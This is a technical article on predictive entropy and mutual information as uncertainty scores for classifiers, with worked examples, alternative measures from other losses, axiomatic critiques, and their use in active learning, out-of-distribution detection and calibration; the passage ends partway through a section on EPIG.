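# Entropy and mutual information as uncertainty scores for active learning, out-of-distribution detection and calibration

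## Entropy, mutual information and the three jobs they are given

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, usually by giving each class a probability. An uncertainty score reduces those probabilities to one number per input. The two best-known scores, predictive entropy and mutual information, come from information theory. Predictive entropy measures how widely the prediction spreads over the classes, and mutual information measures how much several versions of the model disagree. Researchers use these scores to choose examples for labelling, to flag unfamiliar inputs and to judge how often a model is wrong.

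Suppose a network trained to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of the numerals 0 to 9, is given a picture of an ankle boot. The network has no class for footwear, so it spreads its probability over the ten digits. In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to have labelled next, so the question is whether a person should label this image and add it to the training set. In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the question is whether the image is foreign to the training data. In calibration, the question is whether the network's stated probabilities are consistent with how often it is wrong on images like this one.

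The boot image is plainly unlike the training data, and every answer the network can give is wrong, yet a label would be useless if the network only ever has to read digits. A scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7 belongs with the training data, but the network will be wrong about half the time on such images, and a label may teach it very little. So there is no obvious reason why one number should be enough to answer all three questions.

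*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) compares the entropy of an MNIST-trained network's predictions on digits and on clothing images from Fashion-MNIST. Entropy was high for some of the digits and low for some of the clothes.

### Noise and ignorance

For a given input, the predicted distribution is a list of probabilities p(c), one for each class c, which add up to 1. Its Shannon entropy is

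H(p) = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where the sum runs over the classes. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum when all classes have equal shares: about 0.693 nats for two classes and 2.303 for ten.

High entropy can come from noise in the data, called aleatoric uncertainty. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, give the example of a model that predicts coin flips, for which even odds are the best possible prediction however many flips it has seen. High entropy can also come from lack of knowledge, called epistemic uncertainty, when too little data has left the model's parameters poorly determined. The distinction comes from risk analysis and reliability engineering. According to Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*,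 it entered machine learning in 2014 and became widely known there through a 2021 survey by Hüllermeier and Waegeman.

One network's output is not enough to separate the two causes, but the outputs of several networks might be. The usual approach is to train an ensemble of perhaps five or ten networks of the same design, each from a different random starting point. All of them fit the training data about equally well, so each is a plausible model of how digits look. In Bayesian terms, they stand in for samples from the posterior, the probability distribution over parameter settings given the data. The networks should agree where the training data determine the answer, but they can differ elsewhere.

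### The identity

Average the members' predictions and take the entropy of the result. Then

predictive entropy = average entropy + mutual information.

Predictive entropy is the total uncertainty. Average entropy, the mean of the ensemble members' own entropies, is usually treated as the aleatoric part. Mutual information is predictive entropy minus average entropy, and is usually treated as the epistemic part. If every member gives even odds on 1 and 7, all of the uncertainty is average entropy. If half the members are sure of a 1 and half are sure of a 7, the averaged prediction is the same, but all of the uncertainty is mutual information.

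Mutual information is named for the information that the label and the parameters share. It measures how much we would learn, on average, about which parameters are right by seeing the label. If half the members confidently predict a 1 and the other half a 7, the label rules out half of them, but if every member gives the two digits even odds, it rules out none.

The identity can be derived by scoring the ensemble's prediction with log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the label that occurs. If one member, with prediction p, is the true model and the ensemble predicts the average of its members' predictions, q, the expected loss is −Σ p(c) log q(c). This equals H(p) plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q, a measure of mismatch that is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. When we average over the members, treating each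 in turn as the true model, the expected loss becomes the entropy of q, H(p) becomes the members' average entropy, and the divergence becomes the mutual information.

Mutual information is the members' average divergence from their consensus. It can also be read as expected regret, where regret is the part of a predictor's expected loss that exceeds the loss of the best possible predictor. Paplhám and colleagues point out that for a Bayesian model, mutual information is exactly the expected regret under log loss, with the expectation taken over the model's own posterior.

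Mutual information can also never exceed predictive entropy, because average entropy cannot be negative. Smith and Gal point out that mutual information must therefore be low when the averaged prediction is confident. If every member classifies the boot as an 8 with near certainty, both scores will be low and neither will flag it.

### A problem with "reducible"

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that mutual information can conflict with a common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. In Young's example, inputs come from two regions, but all the training data come from the first, where labels are fair coin flips. In the second region, the label always equals a hidden bit, about which the first region carries no information. For a query in the second region, the mutual information is log 2, which is all of the uncertainty,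 and it stays at log 2 however much training data arrives, although a single label from the second region would remove it.

Young concludes that uncertainty is reducible only relative to some way of collecting data. In the boot example, a million more digits would teach the network little about footwear. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as aleatoric noise or as ignorance depending on the model class and the features. A blurred digit, for example, is noise to a network that receives only the blurred image, but it might not be if the digit were captured with a sharper camera.

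### How the identity became standard

The identity was first used in machine learning for active learning. The information-theoretic approach, which dates from the 1950s, is to request the label that should most reduce the entropy of the posterior over the parameters. This reduction is hard to compute because the parameters may number in the millions, or the parameter space may be infinite, and a direct calculation requires updating the posterior for every candidate input and every label it might receive.

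Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, noticed that the expected reduction is the mutual information between label and parameters. Because mutual information is symmetric, it can also be computed as predictive entropy minus average entropy, which requires only the current posterior and entropies over a few classes instead of the huge parameter space. They named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) because it selects inputs where the plausible parameters "disagree about the outcome the most". They also explained that plain entropy can keep selecting inputs in noisy regions or near the boundary between classes, where the model may already have learned that the outcome is uncertain.

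Houlsby and colleagues worked with Gaussian process classifiers, which place a probability distribution directly over functions. Six years later, *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data* (Gal, Islam and Ghahramani, 2017) applied Bayesian active learning to deep image classifiers. It reported significant gains over existing approaches on MNIST and on images of skin lesions.

In the same year, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, presented the identity as a general way to split total uncertainty into an aleatoric and an epistemic term. They showed that the epistemic term is the same quantity as the active-learning objective. On a toy regression problem with 750 data points and noise that varied with the input, the epistemic term was highest where data were scarce, while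 total uncertainty did not pick out those regions. Over 150 rounds of data collection, mutual information led to better models than total entropy on two toy problems and did about equally well on a third. These problems are small and were chosen for their difficult noise, so they show that the split can help but give little evidence of how often it does.

Smith and Gal then used mutual information to detect adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them with high confidence. They hypothesized that such images lie away from natural images, where the training data do not constrain the network, so both predictive entropy and mutual information should rise there. But predictive entropy should also rise on an unaltered digit that could be a 1 or a 7, causing a false alarm, while mutual information should stay low.

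By this point mutual information had been derived as a rule for choosing which examples to label, and there was a plausible argument for using it to detect out-of-distribution inputs. These two uses encouraged the assumption that it measures ignorance in general and so suits any task that needs such a measure. The assumption persists in Gillis and Trappenberg's description of foreign inputs as "precisely where epistemic uncertainty should be highest".

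The argument for the labelling rule is stronger than the argument for detection. The labelling rule follows from a mathematical identity if the goal is to learn about the parameters. The argument for detection relies on an expectation about how networks behave far from their training data, and ordinary training does nothing to make ten digit classifiers disagree about an image of a boot. Neither argument applies to calibration.

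### Ordering and size

An active learner sorts the unlabelled images by an acquisition score and requests labels for the highest-scoring ones. A detector flags every image whose score exceeds a threshold. Both depend only on the ordering of the images, so doubling every score doesn't change which images the learner picks, or which ones the detector flags if its threshold is doubled too. The same holds for selective prediction, in which a model abstains on its most uncertain inputs.

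In a calibrated model, about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are correct, so rescaling the probabilities affects calibration. Entropy is hard to check this way because it does not correspond to a single error rate. With ten classes, an even split between two digits has an entropy of about 0.69 nats, and so does a prediction that puts 86.5% on one digit and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine. If the probabilities are right, the first prediction is wrong half the time and the second about one time in seven. Mutual information is even less closely related to the error rate, since it is zero whenever the ensemble members agree, even if they all split the probability equally between two classes. Researchers therefore usually check the class probabilities, for instance with expected calibration error, which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy.

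Good calibration does not guarantee good ranking, or vice versa. A network that gave each of the ten digits a probability of 10%, whatever the image, would be perfectly calibrated on a balanced set of digits. But its predictions would have the same entropy for every image, so entropy could not rank the images.

The tasks therefore need different metrics. *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for uncertainty-aware machine learning, evaluates active learning by the learning curves that a score produces and OOD detection by ranking metrics. The most common ranking metric is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of foreign images a detector catches against the share of familiar images it flags by mistake as the threshold varies. The area equals the probability that a random foreign image scores higher than a random familiar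 one, so 0.5 means chance performance and 1 means perfect separation. An AUROC applies only to the pair of datasets it was measured on, because some pairs are easier to separate than others. Boots, for example, may be easier to tell from digits than letters are.

Rank correlation compares two orderings of the same items. It is 1 when the orderings match, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) ranked images by various uncertainty scores, using networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. On ordinary test images, whole groups of scores produced nearly the same ordering. On out-of-distribution images of scenes and rooms, the correlations were mostly very low, so the choice of formula matters more there. Paplhám and colleagues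 instead ranked fourteen methods of estimating uncertainty by their success on each of several tasks, then measured how well the rankings agreed.

### Measures and methods

Those two studies vary different things. Gillis and Trappenberg separate the method, which produces a set of predictions, from the measure, which summarises the set in a number. Deep ensembles are a method, and so is test-time dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one network to vary its predictions. Entropy and mutual information are measures. Any such measure can be combined with any method that produces several predictions per input, but some methods run one network once and provide only a score of their own.

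The claim that one metric serves all three jobs can therefore mean that one measure, such as entropy, does best on every task when the model is fixed, or that one method, such as deep ensembles, does best on every task. To test the first claim, a researcher computes entropy and mutual information from the same ensemble's predictions, as Schweighofer and colleagues did with ensembles of ten networks, so any difference in the results comes from the formula. To test the second, the researcher compares methods, such as deep ensembles and dropout. Even if ensembles did best on every task, that would not show whether entropy or mutual information is the better summary of their predictions.

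Comparisons between methods are harder to interpret because changing the method usually changes the predictions as well as the scores. A method can therefore look good at selective prediction because its classifier makes fewer mistakes. Paplhám and colleagues correct for this by placing each method on a scale from the best possible ordering of its own errors to a random one.

The other reason is that disagreement depends on how the members were trained. Young analyses ensembles whose members fit their training data exactly, and finds that their variance at a new input is the square of the initial random weights' scale times a quantity that depends on the input. Doubling that scale would quadruple the disagreement on every image without changing how the images rank. A detector would perform as before if its threshold were adjusted to match, but anyone who used the size of the disagreement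 to measure ignorance would get a different answer from the same data.

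## Computing the scores from an ensemble's predictions

To compute predictive entropy and mutual information for an input, we need M predictions for it, p₁ to p_M, each a full list of class probabilities. We average them class by class to get q, where q(c) = (1/M) Σ pₘ(c). Predictive entropy is H(q), and mutual information is H(q) minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, (1/M) Σ H(pₘ).

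We have to average the networks' probabilities. If we average their raw outputs instead and then convert the result to probabilities, the difference between the two entropies is no longer a mutual information and can be negative. Units vary between papers. Base-2 logarithms give bits instead of nats (one bit is 0.693 nats), and some researchers divide every score by log K, where K is the number of classes, so that it runs from 0 to 1.

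### Where the predictions come from

A deep ensemble gives one prediction per network, so getting M predictions requires training M networks. According to Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, this usually keeps M between five and ten. An ensemble of that size is a coarse sample of the plausible networks, which affects mutual information in particular. When they reduced ensembles of CIFAR-10 networks from ten members to five, mutual information fell from 0.071 to 0.059 on the 0-to-1 scale, while average entropy stayed at 0.048. Mutual information values from ensembles of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

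*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) splits disagreement into two parts. One comes from the particular training set the learner received, and the other from randomness in the training procedure, such as the initial weights and the order of the batches. The members of a deep ensemble usually share one training set, in which case their disagreement reflects only the second part.

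Test-time dropout gets its M predictions by running one network M times. A Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network. It fits a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights, wide in the directions where changing the weights hardly affects the training loss, and draws M sets of weights from it. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) points out that ensembles need several trained models, dropout needs an architecture that supports it, and Laplace approximations need curvature estimates from the training data, which outsiders rarely have for a large language model.

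The choice of method can change the scores substantially. Wimmer and colleagues reduced MNIST digits to 3 × 3 pixels and computed both terms with two methods. A deep ensemble gave an average entropy of 0.529 and a mutual information of 0.012, again on the 0-to-1 scale. A Laplace approximation gave 0.386 and 0.313. By the usual reading, the ensemble's uncertainty was almost all noise, while nearly half of the Laplace approximation's was ignorance. Digits with so few pixels really are ambiguous, which favours the ensemble's result, but both results came from the same formula, so the formula can't be used to decide between them.

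An evidential network needs only one run to output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of class probabilities. The scores are computed from that distribution, without sampling networks. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, object that this makes a strong assumption about the form of the uncertainty. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, avoid the approach because critics have argued that it doesn't represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully.

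For example, with two classes, a Dirichlet distribution with parameters (1, 1) represents complete ignorance, because all probabilities of class 1 are equally plausible. One with parameters (100, 100) is concentrated near 0.5, as it would be for a well-studied coin. Both give each label a probability of one half, so a training label fits them equally well. Something other than the labels, such as a penalty term in the training objective, therefore has to determine how concentrated the network's predicted distribution is.

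### A worked example

The table gives the three terms, in nats, for four inputs to a two-member ensemble with two classes. Each member's prediction is its probability of class 1.

| Input | Members | Averaged prediction | Predictive entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| B | 0.95, 0.10 | 0.525 | 0.692 | 0.262 | 0.430 |
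| C | 0.95, 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.423 | 0.077 |
| D | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |

The averaged prediction is 0.5 for A and D and close to 0.5 for B. Predictive entropy depends only on this average, so it is almost identical for the three inputs. Mutual information, however, is zero for A and more than twenty times higher for B than for D. C has the lowest predictive entropy of the four inputs but the second-highest mutual information.

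We would also learn more about the members from a label for B than from one for D. If B turns out to belong to class 1, the first member's credibility rises from 0.5 to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.10), or about 0.90. The same label would raise it only to 0.6 for D and would not change it for A.

### How high mutual information can go

Mutual information cannot exceed the predictive entropy, and for an ensemble of M members it also cannot exceed log M. Each member contributes 1/M of the average prediction q, so q(c) is at least pₘ(c)/M for every class c, and the ratio pₘ(c)/q(c) is at most M. A member's divergence from the average is the mean of the logarithm of that ratio under pₘ, so it is at most log M. Mutual information is the average of these divergences over the members, so it has the same limit.

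An ensemble's mutual information is at most the natural log of the number of members, and it reaches this limit only when no two members give any probability to the same class. The limit is 0.693 nats for two members, 1.609 for five and 2.303 for ten. With five members and ten classes, predictive entropy can reach 2.303 nats, but mutual information cannot exceed 1.609.

The second limit comes from the number of classes, K. Predictive entropy is at most log K, so mutual information is at most log K minus the average entropy. For the four inputs in the table, this limit is 0, 0.431, 0.270 and 0.020 nats. A and D are at their limits, and B is just below its limit.

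D's mutual information is low partly because its members are individually so unsure. An input that is both noisy and unfamiliar can't score highly on mutual information, because total entropy has a maximum and the noise already accounts for most of it. Anyone who uses average entropy to measure noise and mutual information to measure ignorance has to allow for this, since a high value of one forces a low value of the other.

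### The same construction with other losses

Entropy and mutual information come from log loss, and other losses give other scores in the same way. A scoring rule assigns a loss to predicting a distribution q when the label is y. Let L(q, p) be the expected loss of predicting q when the labels follow the distribution p. The rule is proper if no prediction has a lower expected loss than the true distribution, so L(q, p) ≥ L(p, p) for every q. It is strictly proper if every prediction other than p has a higher expected loss.

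If the ensemble predicts its average, q, and we treat each member's prediction pₘ in turn as the truth, the mean of L(q, pₘ) is the total uncertainty. This mean equals L(q, q) because the expected loss is linear in the true distribution. The mean of L(pₘ, pₘ) is the aleatoric term, the loss that would remain if we knew which member was right. The epistemic term is the total minus the aleatoric term, and it cannot be negative if the scoring rule is proper.

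Hofman and colleagues work this out for three losses. Brier loss is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Zero-one loss is 1 if the most probable class is wrong and 0 if it is right.

| Loss | Total | Aleatoric (mean over members) | Epistemic (mean over members) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | H(q) | H(pₘ) | Kullback–Leibler divergence from pₘ to q |
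| Brier | 1 − Σ q(c)² | 1 − Σ pₘ(c)² | Σ (pₘ(c) − q(c))² |
| Zero-one | 1 − max q(c) | 1 − max pₘ(c) | max pₘ(c) − pₘ(c*), where c* is the top class of q |

For the four inputs, the epistemic terms are:

| Input | Log | Brier | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.430 | 0.361 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.077 | 0.045 | 0 |
| D | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.1 |

All three rank B first. For zero-one loss, B's score is calculated from how much expected loss each member assigns to following the average, beyond that of its own best choice. The average slightly favours class 1. The first member also favours class 1, so following the average adds no expected loss if that member is right. The second member gives class 1 a probability of 0.1 and class 2 a probability of 0.9, so choosing class 1 instead of class 2 adds 0.8 to the expected loss if that member is right. The mean of 0 and 0.8 is 0.4.

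Whether C or D scores higher depends on the loss. The members' probabilities are further apart for C, so its log and Brier scores are higher. But both members favour class 1 for C, so knowing which was right would not change the decision, and the zero-one score is 0. For D, the members' probabilities are close together but on opposite sides of 0.5, so the decision depends on which member is right, and the zero-one score is above 0. Hofman and colleagues acknowledge that considerable epistemic uncertainty about the probabilities can remain when the zero-one score is 0. The score can be 0 while the members still differ because zero-one loss is proper but not strictly proper.

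The log and Brier terms are more closely related. With two classes, the Brier term is twice the variance of the members' probabilities, and Alamri and colleagues prove that mutual information in nats is never less than the Brier term. They also show that when the members' probabilities vary little, mutual information is roughly their variance divided by 2μ(1 − μ), where μ is the averaged probability. When μ is near 0.5, the divisor is also about 0.5, so the two scores are nearly equal, as they are for D. The divisor shrinks as μ approaches 0 or 1, so the same variance gives higher mutual information.

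With this family, choosing a measure partly means choosing a loss. A score derived from zero-one loss fits an application that counts mistakes, whereas a forecaster whose probabilities feed into later calculations has reason to prefer log or Brier loss. Hofman and colleagues therefore argue that no single measure should serve every task.

### Which model predicts, and what stands in for the truth

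Even with log loss fixed, mutual information is one of several possible scores. Schweighofer and colleagues arrange these scores in a grid. The rows specify which model makes the prediction: one chosen network, the ensemble's average, or a network drawn at random for each input. The columns specify what stands in for the unknown true distribution: one reference network, the average, or every network in turn.

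In each cell, total uncertainty is the cross-entropy −Σ p(c) log t(c), where p is the prediction and t is the stand-in for the truth. It is the sum of the entropy of p, which they call aleatoric uncertainty, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to t, which they call epistemic uncertainty. The next table gives the epistemic term for input B, with the first member as the chosen network and the second as the reference.

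| Predicting model | One reference network | Averaged prediction | Every network in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen network | 1.994 | 0.451 | 0.997 |
| Averaged prediction | 0.567 | 0 | 0.663 |
| A random network | 0.997 | 0.430 | 1.093 |

Mutual information is the middle entry of the bottom row. Every entry in that row is 0.430 higher than the one above it. The total uncertainty is the same in both rows, because the predictions can be averaged before or after taking the cross-entropy with the same result, so only the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty changes. If a random network predicts and the average stands in for the truth, 0.430 of the 0.692 nats for input B are epistemic. If the average also makes the prediction, all 0.692 are aleatoric. The same predictive entropy can therefore count as total uncertainty or as purely aleatoric uncertainty, depending on which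 model we assume is predicting.

The top row suits a common case where a company deploys one network and uses others only to judge its reliability. The left-hand column applies when there is a natural reference, such as a large language model that checks the output of a smaller one.

The right-hand column is based on an objection to mutual information. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, argued that the standard formula treats the averaged prediction as the truth, although it may be that no plausible network makes that prediction. For input B, the members' probabilities are 0.95 and 0.10, but their average is 0.525. They proposed comparing the networks with one another instead, which gives the bottom-right entry, the expected pairwise divergence. It equals the mutual information plus the mean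 divergence from the average to each member, or 0.430 + 0.663 for input B.

The pairwise score has no upper limit. If one member gives a class zero probability and another does not, the score is infinite, so a single overconfident network can dominate it. Mutual information stays finite because the average prediction gives nonzero probability to every class that has nonzero probability under any member.

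The objection also applies to only one reading of the formula. In the derivation from log loss, the members are the candidates for the truth, and the average is used only as the prediction, so it doesn't have to be true. Mutual information is then the expected extra log loss from predicting with the average without knowing which member is right. The pairwise score instead measures the expected extra log loss from predicting with a randomly chosen member.

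### Wimmer and colleagues' axioms

The most influential criticism of mutual information starts from a list of properties that uncertainty measures ought to have. Wimmer and colleagues describe the ensemble's state as a distribution of belief over possible class probabilities, and propose six axioms:

- **A0:** Total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are never negative.
- **A1:** Epistemic uncertainty is zero when all the belief is on one set of class probabilities.
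- **A2:** Epistemic and total uncertainty are highest when every set of class probabilities is equally plausible.
- **A3:** Spreading the belief more widely around the same mean never lowers epistemic or total uncertainty. A strict version requires both to rise.
- **A4:** Moving the belief towards even odds, without changing its spread, never lowers aleatoric or total uncertainty. This also has a strict version.
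- **A5:** Moving the belief without changing its spread leaves epistemic uncertainty unchanged.

They conclude that mutual information violates A2, A3 and A5, and that predictive entropy violates the strict version of A3 because it depends only on the mean. The three objections to mutual information are not equally strong.

The charge that mutual information violates A3 is mistaken. Wimmer and colleagues' example compares a belief with a mean of 0.7 to one with a mean of 0.5, so it doesn't spread a belief around the same mean. When the mean stays the same, so does predictive entropy. Spreading the predictions out cannot raise their average entropy, because entropy is concave. Mutual information is predictive entropy minus that average, so it cannot fall. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) generalize this argument to strictly proper scoring rules in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine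 Learning*. Toure and Stephens repeat the original claim, as do Grünefeld and colleagues.

Mutual information violates A2. With two classes, if every probability of class 1 between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, mutual information is only 0.193 nats and average entropy is 0.5 nats. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 0.693 nats when the probability of class 1 is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Wimmer and colleagues find this odd, because in the second case we at least know that the outcome is certain, just not which class it will be. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance.

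But A2 is incompatible with the strict version of A3. If we start from the even spread and replace each probability p with 1 in a fraction p of cases and with 0 in the rest, the mean is unchanged but the belief spreads out to the two extremes. Strict A3 then requires epistemic uncertainty to rise, but under A2 it was already at its maximum. The behaviour that Wimmer and colleagues criticise also makes sense for choosing labels, since a single label would settle the question when the only candidates are 0 and 1.

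Mutual information also violates A5. D's members give probabilities 0.2 apart, and their mutual information is 0.020. Members with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.75 are just as far apart, but their mutual information is 0.042. This is a defect only if a gap of 0.2 should mean the same thing everywhere on the probability scale.

### Replacements, and the case for the entropy measures

*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) proposes measures that satisfy A5. The measures treat a problem with K classes as K yes-or-no questions, one per class, and split the variance of each answer into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. If a member's probability for the class is θ, the aleatoric part is the mean of θ(1 − θ) over the members, and the epistemic part is the variance of θ across them. Summing over the classes gives scores for the whole input,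 and these sums equal the Brier terms above.

The label-wise scores also show which classes the uncertainty concerns. Sale and colleagues applied them to an ensemble trained to distinguish types of cancer from PET/CT scans. For one scan, epistemic uncertainty was negligible for melanoma but high for lung cancer and lymphoma. They suggest asking an expert to label more examples of those two classes, which a single score for the scan could not have identified. The label-wise approach works with entropy as well as variance, although the entropy version still violates A5.

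*Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The uncertainty score is the distance from the distribution of the ensemble's predictions to a reference state of certainty. If that reference is the nearest state in which all members agree, the epistemic distances for inputs A to D are 0, 0.425, 0.15 and 0.1. These values depend only on the gap between the two members' predictions, so shifting both predictions by the same amount would not change them.

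None of this shows that A5 is desirable. Alamri and colleagues prove that, within the scoring-rule family, disagreement stays the same under every such shift only if the loss is quadratic. Requiring A5 therefore amounts to choosing squared loss, and someone with grounds for using log loss has no reason to accept the axiom. The variance-based epistemic score also fails to satisfy A2. For two classes, the variance is 1/12 when every probability is equally plausible and 1/4 when the belief is split evenly between 0 and 1.

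Toure and Stephens go further and argue that violating A5 is useful. The variance of a class's probability cannot exceed μ(1 − μ), where μ is its mean, so it is always small for a rare class. Suppose two members give a dangerous disease probabilities of 0 and 0.02. Their variance is the same as for probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, but their mutual information is about 35 times higher. In medicine, the first disagreement surely matters more, because one member rules the disease out and the other doesn't, while both members of the second pair give it roughly even odds.

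To keep this sensitivity and still show which classes are responsible for the uncertainty, Toure and Stephens take the variance of each class's probability across the ensemble members and divide it by twice the mean. The sum of these values over all classes approximates the mutual information. The approximation is least reliable for very rare classes, so they provide a check that flags inputs where the members' probabilities are too skewed to use it.

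The choice between these epistemic measures may matter less in practice than the dispute suggests. Sale and colleagues compared mutual information with the variance-based and label-wise entropy scores in OOD detection, and the measures' AUROCs were within 0.02 of each other on all four pairs of datasets.

A more serious criticism concerns the interpretation of average entropy as noise. Before seeing any data, a two-class learner that considers every probability equally plausible has an average entropy of 0.5 nats. The true noise could be anything from 0 to 0.693 nats, so the 0.5 reflects only the starting assumption. Wimmer and colleagues argue that an ideal measure would count all the uncertainty at this stage as epistemic. But if total uncertainty is the sum of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and the total and epistemic terms are both at their shared maximum, the aleatoric term must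 be zero even when the data are noisy. They therefore doubt that ideal measures of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty could add up to the total.

Replacing entropy with variance does not solve this problem, because the aleatoric term is still an average computed from the members' predictions, not a fixed property of the data. When Wimmer and colleagues increased the training set of a CIFAR-10 ensemble from 1% of the available images to all of them, average entropy fell from 0.71 to 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale, although the noise in the photographs had not changed.

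## Choosing which examples to label

In most active learning experiments that compare entropy with mutual information, entropy does at least as well. If mutual information has an advantage over entropy anywhere, it should be in active learning, because Houlsby and colleagues derived it as a rule for choosing which examples to label.

### The labelling loop

Pool-based active learning starts with a small labelled set and a large pool of unlabelled inputs, such as photographs, rows of a table, or pairs of chatbot answers for people to choose between. In each round, the learner trains a model on the labelled set, computes an acquisition score for every input in the pool, and requests labels for the highest-scoring inputs. These inputs then join the labelled set. The rounds continue until the labelling budget runs out.

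Paplhám and colleagues ran this loop on CIFAR-10. They started with 1,000 labelled images out of 50,000, then in each of nine rounds added 1,000 more and retrained the network from scratch. When they chose the images at random, test accuracy rose from 59.0% at 2,000 labels to 86.3% at 10,000.

The usual metric is the normalised area under the accuracy–budget curve (NAUC), which is the mean test accuracy over the rounds. It was 0.776 for those random choices. Because NAUC averages over all rounds, early gains raise it more than late ones. A learner whose accuracy goes from 0.50 to 0.70 to 0.85 ends with a better model than one that goes from 0.60 to 0.75 to 0.80, but has a lower NAUC (0.683 compared with 0.717).

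NAUCs from different experiments are not comparable. The *probly* benchmark also started from 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, added 1,000 in each of nine rounds and used the same type of network, but its NAUC for random choice was 0.794.

Random selection is a surprisingly hard baseline to beat because a random sample of the pool usually resembles the test data, with plenty of the common kinds of input and few near-duplicates. Taking only the highest-scoring inputs loses both advantages.

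### Scores from the averaged prediction

Entropy sampling requests labels for the inputs with the highest predictive entropy. Least-confidence sampling ranks inputs by one minus the highest class probability. Margin sampling picks the inputs with the smallest gap between the two highest probabilities. With two classes, all three rules rank the pool identically. With more classes, the rankings can differ, as these three predictions show.

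| Class probabilities | Entropy (nats) | One minus top probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.742 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 1.089 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.950 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Margin sampling would pick the top row first, because two classes are almost tied. Entropy sampling would pick it last, because the third class is so unlikely. But whether the model's answer is right depends mostly on the two nearly tied classes. With hundreds of classes, small probabilities spread over many of them can raise the entropy considerably even when the top class is well ahead. With three or more classes, recalibrating the probabilities can also change the order in which examples are picked.

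All three rules use only the averaged prediction, so they can't distinguish label noise from the model's lack of knowledge. If an input's label is as random as a coin flip, similar inputs will keep the highest possible score however many of them the learner labels, and the learner could use its whole labeling budget on them.

### BALD and obscure inputs

BALD avoids that problem by requesting labels for the inputs with the highest mutual information. When a Bayesian model can get only one new label, this choice gives the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about its parameters.

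But the goal is usually accurate prediction, and much of what a learner could find out about its parameters does little to improve its predictions. Suppose the pool of digit images includes a few in mirror writing, which the network will almost never have to read. If the members disagree about these digits, BALD will request their labels. The labels may reveal a lot about how the network should treat mirror writing, but they will hardly change its test accuracy. Since the learner picks the top-ranked inputs, a small share of such images in a large pool can fill a whole batch.

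### What one label is worth

Paplhám and colleagues show that the ideal score for choosing a single example to label is expected error reduction, a rule that Roy and McCallum proposed in 2001. For each label that a candidate input might receive, we retrain the model with that label added and measure the new model's expected loss over the whole test distribution. The score is the current loss minus the average of these new losses, weighted by the probability of each label. The loss from noise is the same before and after retraining, so it cancels, and the score equals the expected fall in average regret.

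Mutual information also estimates regret, but only the current model's regret at the candidate itself. If labelling a mirror-written digit would reduce regret by 0.40 on all mirror-written digits, and these make up 1% of the test data, average regret would fall by 0.40 × 0.01 = 0.004. Labelling a more ordinary digit might reduce regret by only 0.05, but on 60% of the test data, which would lower the average by 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03. Labelling the ordinary digit would therefore reduce average regret by more than seven times as much, yet a score computed separately for each input would rank the mirror-written one higher.

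Expected error reduction takes far too much computation to calculate exactly for a neural network. With 49,000 candidates and ten classes, as on CIFAR-10, choosing one label would take 490,000 training runs. The calculation also requires the true label probabilities, which are unknown. Roy and McCallum used the model's own predictions in place of these probabilities and the pool in place of the test distribution. Even an exact version would be ideal only for choosing the next label. Two labels might help little separately but a lot together, and a learner that chooses one at a time can miss such pairs.

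In 2023, Bickford Smith and colleagues proposed a cheaper way to account for the rest of the test data, called expected predictive information gain (EPIG). Where BALD measures the information that a candidate's label carries about the parameters, EPIG measures the information that it carries about the labels of other inputs, which are drawn at random from those the model will have to predict:

EPIG(x) = average over target inputs x* of I(y; y*),

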